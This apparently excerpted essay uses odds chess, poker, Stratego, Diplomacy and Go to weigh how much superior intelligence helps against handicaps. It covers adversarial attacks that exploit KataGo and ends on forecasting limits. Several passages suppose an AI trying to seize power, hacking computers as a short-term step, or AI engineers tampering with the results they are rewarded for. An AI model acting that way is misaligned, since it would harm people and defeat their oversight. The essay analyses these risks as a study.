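Contempt alone did not work well for larger handicaps. *Leela Chess Zero's The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that, with a bishop missing, the network played as if the bishop were still on the board and neglected the weak pawns that the bishop would have protected. So the developers trained new networks on odds games between the existing bot and an engine that, according to Marcogio9, imitated strong human play. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* identifies the imitators as Maia networks, which predict human moves. Without relying on contempt, the new networks could recognise positions that are difficult for a human, and they needed less search to do so.

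Another problem was that Leela stopped setting traps if it searched for long enough. It explores a tree of possible continuations, returning most often to the most promising moves for each side, so the longer it searches, the closer its model of the opponent comes to perfect play. Eventually it finds the answer to each of its own traps. Joshi's remedy, called search-contempt, limits how good the modelled opponent can get. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the search picks the opponent's replies at random, in fixed proportions that match how often it tried each one during those visits. The search for the engine's own moves keeps improving.

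Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, going from 800 positions to 20,000 made Leela worse, an unusual result that arose because the engine was searching more thoroughly with a poor model of its opponent. With a better model, the extra search helped a great deal. If the percentages in the last column are read as expected scores, 25 times as much search added about 200 rating points, or 44 per doubling, compared with about 50 per doubling between 100 and 800 positions. That is close to the logarithmic pattern that Takahashi expects of computing power. Joshi also reports that the better opponent model added about 150 points against humans online.

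All this casts doubt on the size of titotal's result, though not on its logic. He had a Lichess rating of 1600 in games of moderate length. *Leela Chess Zero's Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the early queen-odds bot at about 1800 on that scale in early 2024, before the new networks and search. By the formula, he would have scored about 24% against it. He might do better with unlimited time, but his 90% score against Stockfish mostly reflected how poorly Stockfish plays without a queen.

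### Grandmasters at knight odds

On 30 March 2024 the Czech grandmaster David Navara, rated 2688, played ten games against Leela, which started each game without a knight. He won six, drew two and lost two. In the previous month Leela had scored 92% in more than 1,100 games without its queenside knight, against players with an average rating of 2389. *GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024) reports that Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 of the bot's games by hand. He settled on a few rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple, avoid lasting weaknesses and watch the clock.

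Navara made the match harder for himself by shortening the time limits. He won the first two games easily with five minutes per player plus three seconds per move, then cut the time to three minutes plus two seconds, and later to three minutes plus one. Both of his losses came at these shorter limits. In the first loss, Sadler thought Navara's position was still winning late in the game, but Navara had almost no time left to work out how to win.

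Then the bots improved. In late 2024 Leela, with its new network, won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, at 15 minutes each plus ten seconds per move. In January 2025 Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost 8.5 to 0.5 at three minutes plus two seconds. That May, Nakamura lost 13 of 16 games at the same speed and won one. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, points out that this was comparatively good, because other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, with no wins.

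Long games went differently. Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster, played eight classical games against Leela at knight odds in January 2025, winning two, losing one and drawing five. Both wins came at the start. Kaufman reports in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025, with posts by Uri Blass) that the team raised the engine's search limit from 20,000 positions to 30,000 after three games, and that the engine did not lose again. He admits that this could be chance, and five games are too few to tell.

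### A rook down

The best test so far took place on 29 November 2025, when players at the Jerusalem chess club faced Leela in games of 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Wins and draws earned cash prizes, and the players sat together, which made cheating difficult. In 31 games Leela started without a rook. *Leela Chess Zero's Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, by Kaufman, gives its record in those games as 18 wins, 8 draws and 5 losses.

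That is 22 points out of 31, or 71%, which the formula converts to 155 points above the opponents' average of 2166, giving Leela a performance rating of 2321. Leela ran on a home computer, played up to 12 games at once and moved at blitz speed, while its opponents could take two hours for a game. Against the titled players, its performance rating was 2417. One reason for caution is that 12 of the 17 players who faced rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings.

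No human won with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's measure, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. The winners' scores are high partly because Lichess bases accuracy on how far each move lowers a player's winning chances, so anyone who starts a rook ahead and never gives the lead away will score high. The losses are more informative, because they show that a master with plenty of time can play well for most of a game and still lose after starting a rook up. In Leela Chess Zero's account, the engine usually reduced its deficit a little at a time until one serious error by the human made the game close, and then won through further small errors. The humans who won simplified into endgames.

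Textbook piece values are misleading here. Taking the loss of one particular pawn as 1, Kaufman rates a missing knight at about 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 or slightly more, and a queen at 8. He thinks the usual figures describe pieces in an endgame, not at the start. This explains titotal's odd result with two bishops. They are worth only one point more than a rook on the textbook count, but about three points more on Kaufman's.

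In fast games, the same handicap of a missing rook was not enough for the world's best players. In the blitz games Kaufman collected, played since February 2025 against grandmasters in the top 50, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. Its opponents' ratings averaged 2714, and its performance rating was 2909. Nakamura again did better than most, but *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he lost 9.5 to 4.5 and that the larger handicap made less difference than expected.

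### Time to think

The two rook-odds records differ by about 600 rating points, mainly because of the clock. In a 60-move game, three minutes plus two seconds per move gives each player five minutes, while the Jerusalem limit gives two hours, 24 times as long. So 24 times as much thinking was worth about 600 points to the humans. In Joshi's experiment at queen odds, 25 times as much search was worth only about 200 points to the engine. The comparison is rough because the handicaps and opponents differed, but its direction matches what Leela Chess Zero had observed in 2024. Extra time helps the side with more pieces, which mainly needs to avoid mistakes, much more than it helps the side trying to cause them. Any player who can win with a given handicap in a slow game should therefore be evenly matched at some faster speed. Kaufman guesses that for Nakamura at knight odds, that speed is about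 ten minutes plus five seconds per move.

This matters because nearly all of the most spectacular results come from short games. In games of one minute each, Leela without its queen won 338 games, drew 50 and lost 58 against players with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat the bot over 30 consecutive blitz games in which it played without its queen and the opponent played without a knight. *Leela Chess Zero's Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess (2026)* reports that the bot scored over 86% against the first challengers, so he allowed challengers one extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Only Jeffery Xiong, who has a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, won, by 20 to 14. Wins against the bot took more than 70 moves on average, so even one extra second per move helped a lot.

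The chess programmer Christopher Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, argues that bullet and blitz games prove nothing, because players at those speeds make mistakes simply by overlooking things. He asks for games of at least half an hour. Kaufman replied that slow games with strong players are hard to arrange and easier to cheat in, and that one can assume a performance several hundred points lower at long time limits. He also conceded that at full queen odds a human usually has to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose.

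These reports from early 2025 to early 2026 allow rough estimates of the break-even rating for the best odds bots, on the FIDE scale:

| Handicap | Blitz | Classical |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | over 3000 | about 2600 |
| Rook | about 2900 | about 2400 |
| Queen for knight | about 2600 | no good data |
| Two knights | no good data | about 2000 |
| Queen | a little under 2400 | no good data |

Kaufman's classical figure for two knights is a guess for experienced adults. Leela's performance rating was only 1743 in the five Jerusalem games at that handicap, three of which were against underrated juniors. Kaufman opened a blitz challenge at two-knight odds on 21 March 2026 and expected that winning it would again take a player of about Xiong's strength.

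An engine that plays at about 3500 with all its pieces therefore drops by roughly 900 points in a slow game when it starts without a knight, and by some 600 more without the second. Nobody knows how much further the bots can improve, but even perfect play cannot save a side that starts a queen down unless the opponent makes mistakes. How much they can gain at odds depends on those mistakes, so it shrinks as the opponent gets more time, more skill or a simpler position.

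### How the weaker side holds out

People who beat the bots play much as titotal did, trading pieces, keeping their kings safe and avoiding complications. Kaufman explains that trading helps the player who is ahead because a lead of 5 to 4 is better than a lead of 9 to 8. Trades also leave the engine with fewer pieces to use. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games in his life, beat Leela on his ninth attempt when the engine started without its bishops and knights. Late in such a game, Leela had so few possible moves that he could check each one for danger.

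Leela does the opposite, though it still makes some trades. Sadler shows it exchanging pieces for the opponent's most active ones, then using pawns to hem in those that remain. An opponent can be a knight ahead and have no useful way to use the extra piece. In the queen-for-knight games, Leela often aimed for closed positions in which the human could not see how to win without giving some material back.

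Humans also improve with practice against the bot, while each version of it stays the same. Xiong had a losing record on his first day. Another commenter, with a Lichess blitz rating of about 2470, played about 70 games at queen odds before he was scoring more than half. The Lichess post *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* recounts a win with an opening line that its author calls 250 years old. Prepared plans have beaten superhuman Go programs too. But the engine could also adapt. Leela learned from a model of human players in general, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that a future bot could use one opponent's past games to predict that person's mistakes.

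A defender who only needs to avoid defeat has an easier job. In Jerusalem the humans won 16% of the rook-odds games but avoided losing in 42%. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, a Colombian amateur with a Lichess blitz rating of 2082, posted his attempts in the forum thread about Nakamura's rook-odds match. In the drawn games he shows, he locked the pawns together and moved a knight or his king back and forth until the game was drawn by repetition. He lost 9 of 14 games and drew the other 5, for a score of 18%, compared with 25% for the top-50 grandmasters, who were trying to win.

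Leela makes this easier than necessary by accepting repetition when it is still far behind. But no amount of skill can win some positions. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example of a "fortress", where White has extra rooks that can't get at the black king. A beginner can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning. The article argues that this is not reassuring, because an engine with such blind spots still beats every human in an even game. An AI might likewise win a struggle for control of the future without being better than people at everything.

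### Who plays the bots, and who reports it

By December 2025 the five Leela odds bots had played over a million games on Lichess, nearly 700,000 of them without a queen. Those games probably overstate the engine's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* breaks many of them down by handicap and rating, and suggests that players stop or switch to a smaller handicap once they win regularly, while losing players find the challenge interesting and carry on. The bot moves quickly, and people tend to copy its pace even when they have time to think. Some also resign too early, since the games are unrated and the bot always accepts a rematch. The post also gives break-even ratings estimated from this data, with a guess that they are a couple of hundred points too high.

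The Jerusalem games and the prize challenges avoid most of these problems because the players had a reason to try hard. But most of the reports come from people who built or run the bots, especially Kaufman, who is openly enthusiastic about them. The games are public, so others can check the scores.

### How far chess resembles a real conflict

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* recommends a game against Leela for people who feel sure that structural advantages outweigh intelligence, which seems a fair corrective. Soon after 2023, better engines could beat ordinary players at queen odds, a handicap that someone that year could reasonably have cited as proof that a clever machine with few resources is harmless to such players. An existing AI system's failure at a handicap may likewise reflect what its builders trained it to do, and does not reveal how much a cleverer or better-trained system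 could achieve.

Chess also leaves out much of what decides real conflicts. Both players see the whole board, and the rules are fixed, so the engine can't invent a new piece or find a move that its opponent didn't know was legal. titotal grants that secrets, new technology, betrayal and a wider choice of strategies would all favour the cleverer side. Human generals have won while heavily outnumbered, so a 30% advantage in soldiers would be worth much less than an extra queen. Chess players take turns, so a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent still has to wait for the reply. The human player also knows that a game is going on, which people facing a hidden AI might not.

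Other differences favour the defenders. One newly discovered AI, dependent on human electricity and computers, would be far more outmatched by all the world's armed forces than a player is in any odds game. titotal remarks that the AI would find it hard to outthink a missile heading for its data centre. Leela also had around a million games in which losing had no consequences, and its developers corrected its faults between them. An AI planning to seize power could practise in simulations, but it might get only one attempt against the real opponent. Defenders in a real conflict can also call on allies, whereas tournament rules forbid chess players from asking for advice.

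## Games of chance and hidden information

A stronger chess player can nearly always find some way to use the difference in skill, but in rock-paper-scissors greater skill may give no advantage. If your opponent chooses randomly, with an equal chance of each move, you can expect to win a third of the rounds, lose a third and draw a third, whatever you do. A superintelligence would do no better unless it could predict the choices, for instance by learning how the opponent's random number generator works, and that takes access to information more than skill at the game.

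### Strategies that nobody can beat

A mixed strategy is a random choice among moves with fixed probabilities. Choosing rock, paper or scissors with equal probability is one example, and it is also an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player, on average, at least the game's value, which is the average result when both sides play perfectly. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a strategy.

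In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player breaks even on average against any opponent. But in more complicated games, as Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), even matching an equilibrium player can be difficult, and an opponent who makes poor choices will lose.

A simplified poker hand shows where the winnings come from. The pot holds 100 chips. The bettor's hand is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser, and only the bettor knows which it is. The bettor can show the cards at once or bet another 100 chips, in which case the caller must match the bet or give up the pot. At equilibrium, the bettor bets every winning hand and half the losing ones, so a third of the bets are bluffs. Calling then loses 100 chips two times in three and gains 200 one time in three, which averages zero, the same as folding. The bettor averages 75 chips whatever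 the caller does.

The equilibrium bettor still makes only 75 against a timid caller who always folds. Bluffing with every losing hand would raise that to 100, but the bettor would make only 50 if the caller noticed and began to call every time. Exploiting someone's habits therefore means giving up some protection against a change in those habits.

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) call the timid caller's error a frequency mistake, because folding is right only some of the time. An expected-value mistake, by contrast, loses chips even against an equilibrium player who never adapts. For example, a bettor who shows a winning hand without betting wins 100 chips, when a bet would have won 150 on average.

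Against an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy, no player, however intelligent, can average more than the game's value. A superhuman player can do better only when its opponent departs from equilibrium, so its possible advantage over people depends on how badly they play. A machine that doesn't adapt to its opponents gains only from their expected-value mistakes.

### How long luck can hide an edge

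Poker players measure success in big blinds per 100 hands, the big blind being the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards. Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's win rate at around 5. As an illustration, take a player with that edge whose results over 100 hands have a standard deviation of 90 big blinds. If μ is the average win per 100 hands, σ the standard deviation and n the number of 100-hand blocks, then

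chance of being ahead ≈ Φ(μ√n / σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Skill adds up in proportion to n, while the spread due to luck grows only with √n.

| Hands | Average winnings (big blinds) | Standard deviation | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 90 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 900 | 71% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | about 2,850 | 96% |

At 30 hands an hour, a reasonable pace in a casino, 100,000 hands take more than 3,000 hours. Doubling the edge cuts the number of hands needed to a quarter. But even a player with a very large edge will often lose over one evening. GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium, beat the 2018 computer champion Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. With a standard deviation of 90 big blinds per 100 hands, a player with that edge would be behind after about 41% of 100-hand sessions.

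The player also has to avoid going broke. If we treat the results as a continuous random walk, a player who starts with B big blinds and never adds to them has a chance of roughly exp(−2μB/σ²) of going broke at some point. In the example, that chance is 29% with 1,000 big blinds and under 1% with 4,000. So a small edge becomes decisive only if the player can last through many repetitions, and starting with more money makes that likelier without any gain in skill.

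Real players differ in skill by more than this example assumes. *Beyond Chance?* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015) studied hundreds of millions of records from online games for real money. Its simulations suggested that skill outweighs chance over 1,500 hands or more. That is far fewer hands than in the table, probably because the online games mixed good players with bad ones.

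Researchers can also remove much of the luck from the measurement with a method called AIVAT, which estimates how much lucky cards and chance decisions helped each side and subtracts this from the result. Provost and colleagues report that it cuts the standard deviation to a third, so a tenth as many hands give the same confidence. This helps show which player is better, but it doesn't change the chips each player actually wins or loses, which still depend partly on luck.

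### Pluribus and the trouble with a third player

In 2019, Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. It learned by playing against copies of itself, starting with random moves. After each simulated hand, it calculated how much better or worse each alternative action would have done and added the difference to that action's running total, called regret. It then chose actions with high regret more often. Training took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

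During a game, Pluribus also searched for a better plan than the one it had learned. Chess programs judge a position by assuming fixed play afterwards, which fails when information is hidden. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who assumes the opponent will always mix evenly could conclude that playing rock every time is fine. Pluribus instead assumed that each player could choose among four ways to continue, so an unbalanced plan would look bad. Before acting on the hand it had, it also worked out what it would do with every hand it might hold, because opponents soon learn to fold against a player who bets only with the best cards.

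Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, after the luck adjustment, over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, with a standard error of 2.5. When two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, it won 3.2 per 100, with a standard error of 1.5. Facebook AI, which helped develop Pluribus, said that poker professionals consider such results a decisive margin of victory. The first win rate is nearly the same as the edge in the example above. If results also varied about as much as in that example, a player with that edge over the professionals would still have been behind in chips after 10,000 hands nearly 30% of the time.

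Pluribus won at six-player poker without the guarantee that protects an equilibrium player in a two-player game. To explain why the guarantee fails with more players, Brown and Sandholm describe a game in which several lemonade sellers each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space the stalls evenly. If each seller picks a different one, the stalls end up bunched together even though nobody miscalculated. Two opponents can also combine against a third. Poker rules forbid that, so six-player poker is an easier test than most six-sided conflicts.

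### Stratego, and what superhuman means there

Stratego is a board game in which each side arranges 40 pieces in secret and tries to capture the other's flag. A player learns what an opposing piece is only when it fights. Each side has over 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em, so methods that track every hidden possibility don't work.

DeepMind's DeepNash reached expert level at Stratego in 2022. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how it learned by self-play, without search or models of particular opponents. Ordinary self-play can cycle through strategies in such games, as when a program learns to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors. DeepNash's training penalised it for moving too far from a reference strategy. Once its play settled, the resulting strategy became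 the new reference, and the process was repeated. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it ranked third among the site's players and won nearly every game against other programs.

Three years later, Ataraxos did better at a training cost of a few thousand dollars. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program uses one network to guess the hidden pieces, then tries out moves against many such guesses. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him.

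That is a score of 85%, or about 300 Elo points. Top chess engines outrate the best humans by more than twice as much, at least nominally. Part of the difference comes from the game. Good Stratego play requires a lot of randomness and risk, and Sokota and colleagues note that competent players therefore beat top players more often than in chess.

A more recent result shows the same thing over more games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online war game where players can't see most of the map. The program came first in all ten weekly rankings while it played on the public ladder. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, but they still won 26% and 36% of their games against it. At those rates, the weaker player would have a meaningful chance, at least one in four, of winning a contest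 that happens only once.

Critics used to cite hidden information as the reason success at board games would not carry over to the world. Mind Matters' *Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World* makes this case, and quotes Noam Brown's complaint from 2018 that most AI researchers had neglected hidden information. Brown then built Pluribus, and Ataraxos has since handled far more hidden information than poker contains, so this version of the objection is weaker now. A narrower version remains, because Sokota and colleagues say their methods suit problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator, and nobody has one for a war or a coup.

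### Diplomacy, where players need allies

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight for control of Europe before the First World War, without dice. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and they don't have to keep their promises. Since all seven start with similar forces, hardly anyone can win without help.

Meta announced its Diplomacy program, Cicero, in 2022. A planning component used the board and the conversation to predict each player's moves and choose Cicero's own. A language model trained on human games then wrote messages to fit the plan, and filters blocked messages that made no sense or revealed too much. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero averaged 25.8% of the available points, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. That put it in the top tenth of players with more than one game.

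An equal share among seven players is about 14% of the points. Cicero took nearly twice that, leaving three quarters to the others. It was not superhuman, and a better program would take more. But a player who is visibly winning gives the other six a reason to cooperate against it, and a strong negotiator succeeds partly by helping allies, who also score.

A small experiment with language models suggests that negotiation can reduce an advantage in planning. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had different models play France against the same opponents. Without messages, OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, which would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.021). With three rounds of negotiation before each set of moves, the lead was 0.65 points and could easily have been luck (p = 0.79). *Democratizing Diplomacy* suggests that o3 did better when it had no negotiated obligations. But the main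 benchmark had only 20 games per model, so the lead may not really have shrunk. The game engine also rejected 6–14% of the models' orders as invalid. Specialised programs remain the standard in Diplomacy, and *DipLLM* (2025) used one of them, Cicero, as its strongest opponent in games without messages.

### Language models at the poker table

General-purpose language models play poker much worse than programs built for it, but they have improved quickly. Provost and colleagues had models without tools or special training play 5,000 hands each of two-player hold'em against GTO Wizard AI. GPT-4, released in 2023, lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, more than twice what it would have lost by folding whenever it could. The best model in March 2026, GPT-5.3, lost 16, which is still about three times the margin by which strong professionals win.

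GPT-5.3 made some basic errors. It misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. It also had a more strategic weakness, which was that it played predictably. When its opponent had already raised, it raised again only with the very best hands, so anyone who noticed could fold. Models seem to choose the action that is best for the cards they hold, without considering how they would play all the other hands they might have. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so the loss of 16 covers only expected-value mistakes. An opponent who studied the model's habits could probably win considerably more.

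*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) offers an explanation for why a model that learned poker by reading has learned the vocabulary better than the strategy. Written poker advice tends to cover individual situations, while equilibrium requires choosing how often to take each action across every possible hand. Programs can compute those frequencies, but the output is a mass of numbers that are hard to put into words.

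Better written advice may help, however. *PokerSkill* (2026) gave models structured rules, without a solver or extra training, and claims they performed within the range of solver-based programs on GTO Wizard's benchmark. That range is wide, since Slumbot, a solver-based program, lost to GTO Wizard AI by 19.4.

Many other comparisons are too short to be very informative. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), each model played 100 hands against Slumbot, and both GPT-5-mini and a tiny model with 1.7 billion parameters finished above GPT-5. By the formula above, 100 hands are far too few to reliably detect modest differences in skill. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* is more informative because its 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. It rated GPT-5.2 highest. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that o3 won a five-day contest among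 nine chatbots, which were mostly competent but struggled with bluffing and simple arithmetic. Neither contest shows how the winner would do against good human players.

### How weak programs beat superhuman ones at Go

Go has no luck or hidden information, but it has produced the clearest evidence that a superhuman player can have a serious weakness. Two players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far above human level.

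Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs purely to beat KataGo. The programs played against a frozen copy of KataGo, rather than against themselves as in normal training, and could query its network to predict its replies. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't search ahead, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

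The researchers then blocked that trick and trained a new attacker, which learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it already plays well beyond human strength. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

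This attacker is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it easily. But it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no single rating scale could describe how all three fare against each other.

People could also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would virtually never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several leading Go programs.

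### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's flaw has been hard to fix, even though a person can explain it to a beginner. KataGo's developer began including ring positions in its training in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against this defence and two others, and all three defences failed. For the second defence, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was causing the flaw.

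| Defence | Positions the defender searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of these attacks used a new version of the ring. The 91% came from an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Humans hardly notice the differences between the rings and can defend against all of them in much the same way. KataGo seems to have learned the particular rings in its training but not the general idea.

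The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move instead of 512. But the attacker had needed less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defended program. Tseng and colleagues found that blocking any one known attack takes little computing power, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might remove the remaining weakness. Finding the attacks is harder, and took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

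### Why strong players can still have blind spots

A rating measures how well a player does against the opponents it normally meets. Exploitability measures how much it would lose to the opponent best suited to beat it. A player can have a high rating and still be very exploitable. Suppose a program misplays a certain kind of position that comes up in one ordinary game in 10,000. Fixing the mistake would raise its score by at most 0.01 percentage points, so the problem would not show up in its rating and its developers would not notice it. But an opponent who knows how to steer the game into that position can win nearly every time.

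Self-play tends to leave such gaps. Go has around 10^172 possible positions, and a program that trains against itself sees mainly those that its own moves lead to. If it wrongly evaluates rings as safe, neither copy attacks them, so neither learns to defend them. More searching helps only partly, because the search uses the same faulty evaluations to select which moves to examine.

A true equilibrium strategy would have no such gap, but a program can be superhuman without playing close to an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm mention this as a possible reason people learned to beat the programs that had defeated top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2. Pluribus and Ataraxos held up better against humans who were looking for weaknesses, but they have not faced the same test as KataGo. Niemeijer had 20 games to find a flaw, while the ring attacker trained for the equivalent of more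 than six years on a single graphics processor.

People facing a hostile AI could search for its blind spots at leisure if they had a copy of it, and its makers normally would. But the AI might change before they used what they found, whereas KataGo's frozen copy could not. An AI could also search for blind spots in people, much as Leela did in odds chess, and people are harder to retrain than KataGo.

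## Forecasting, business and investing

KataGo played millions of games under fixed rules before anyone tested it. But a company choosing where to build a factory decides once, and how well the choice turns out depends heavily on later events. If nobody can predict the next ten years well, even a far better thinker may gain little by trying. People have tracked the results of forecasts, careers and investments for decades, and these records give a rough idea of how much people gain from better judgement when the future is hard to predict.

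### The firm with an AI chief executive

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at software engineering, hacking and at least parts of science, but doubt that it would gain much advantage in long-range strategy. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. They think the all-AI firm would have little or no advantage, because AI helps most with work that people can check when it is finished, such as a program or a bridge design, and nobody can properly check a ten-year strategy until the ten years are over.

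An AI adviser might tell managers to sell a product at a loss to gain market share, and the managers could check whether it did. An AI chief executive might follow a plan more like a queen sacrifice in chess, which works only if the player has a good answer to every reply. The company would have to trust such a plan blindly for years. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such plans work outside games, because chance events upset long sequences of moves and countermoves.

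Their main reason is that the gap between the best forecast and a crude one shrinks as forecasts reach further into the future. A computer model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a rule of thumb, but for a day next summer nobody can do much better than the historical average. They quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to work on questions in a "Goldilocks zone", where effort helps most because the answer is neither obvious nor unknowable.

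They also expect long-range planning to be hard to learn. If each step of a plan has a 5% chance of reaching a dead end, only about 0.6% of 100-step attempts succeed, so a system in training would rarely complete a plan and learn from its success. It also couldn't go back ten years and run a company differently, the way a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move.

Barak and Edelman also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, where many readers disagreed. One pointed out that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning would make short-term plans. It could use its better engineering to break into computers this month, then decide what to do next. This seems to be the most damaging reply, because the AI would still be dangerous even if the essay is right about the distant future. Barak and Edelman could answer that a takeover needs years of preparation, such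 as founding companies and building secret laboratories. But each stage of that preparation might be a short task.

Other readers doubted that humans would stay in charge of the human-led firm. A chief executive who always follows the AI's advice has become a figurehead. The firm's AI engineers might also have aims of their own, especially if managers reward them for results that the engineers can tamper with. But one reader thought people with AI advisers would beat an equally able independent AI because others would trust the people more.

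### How far ahead anyone can see

Physicists can calculate the limits of prediction for a chaotic system, in which small errors grow exponentially. A forecaster whose first measurement is off by δ will be off by about δe^(λt) after a time t. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. That happens at the forecast horizon

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

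where λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow, and ln is the natural logarithm.

If errors double every two days (λ is about 0.35 per day), measuring 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast horizon by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. Measuring a million times more precisely extends it by about 40 days. The gains are even smaller in the real atmosphere, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days out, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

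Human affairs sometimes seem to behave differently. Hindustan Times also describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues of "superforecasters", the best performers in large forecasting contests. They could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days, so a fairly modest difference between people stretched the horizon fivefold. If errors about politics doubled every two days, gaining those 240 days would have required measurements 2^120 times more precise, which is absurd. Either errors grow much more slowly than that, or the superforecasters' skill lies in something other than precise measurement, such as knowing how often similar events happened in the past.

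A mathematical objection to the essay was that chaos theory describes systems that stay within bounds, as temperatures do, whereas wealth and technology can keep growing. Barak answered that a simple rule can capture such trends and that the rest is noise. This is a fair reply about predicting growth, but it matters less to someone trying to cause it. If a country's economy grows by 7% a year and its rival's grows by 5%, the ratio of the first to the second will increase by a factor of 2.6 over 50 years. The country's leaders can achieve this without knowing what the world will look like in year 50, as long as they can sustain the two-point lead.

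An actor can also control events instead of predicting them. Nobody can predict which way a broomstick standing on its end will fall, but most people can learn to balance one on their palm by moving their hand whenever the stick tips. Since 1990, physicists have similarly used small, well-timed pushes to keep chaotic systems near a regular cycle.

Fast reactions are particularly useful when errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every two days, it grows by only 1.5% between hourly checks but becomes 128 times larger between fortnightly ones. But reacting requires some way of acting on the system, and even the owner of the world's best weather model can't stop a hurricane. In a conflict, the opponent is also acting on the system.

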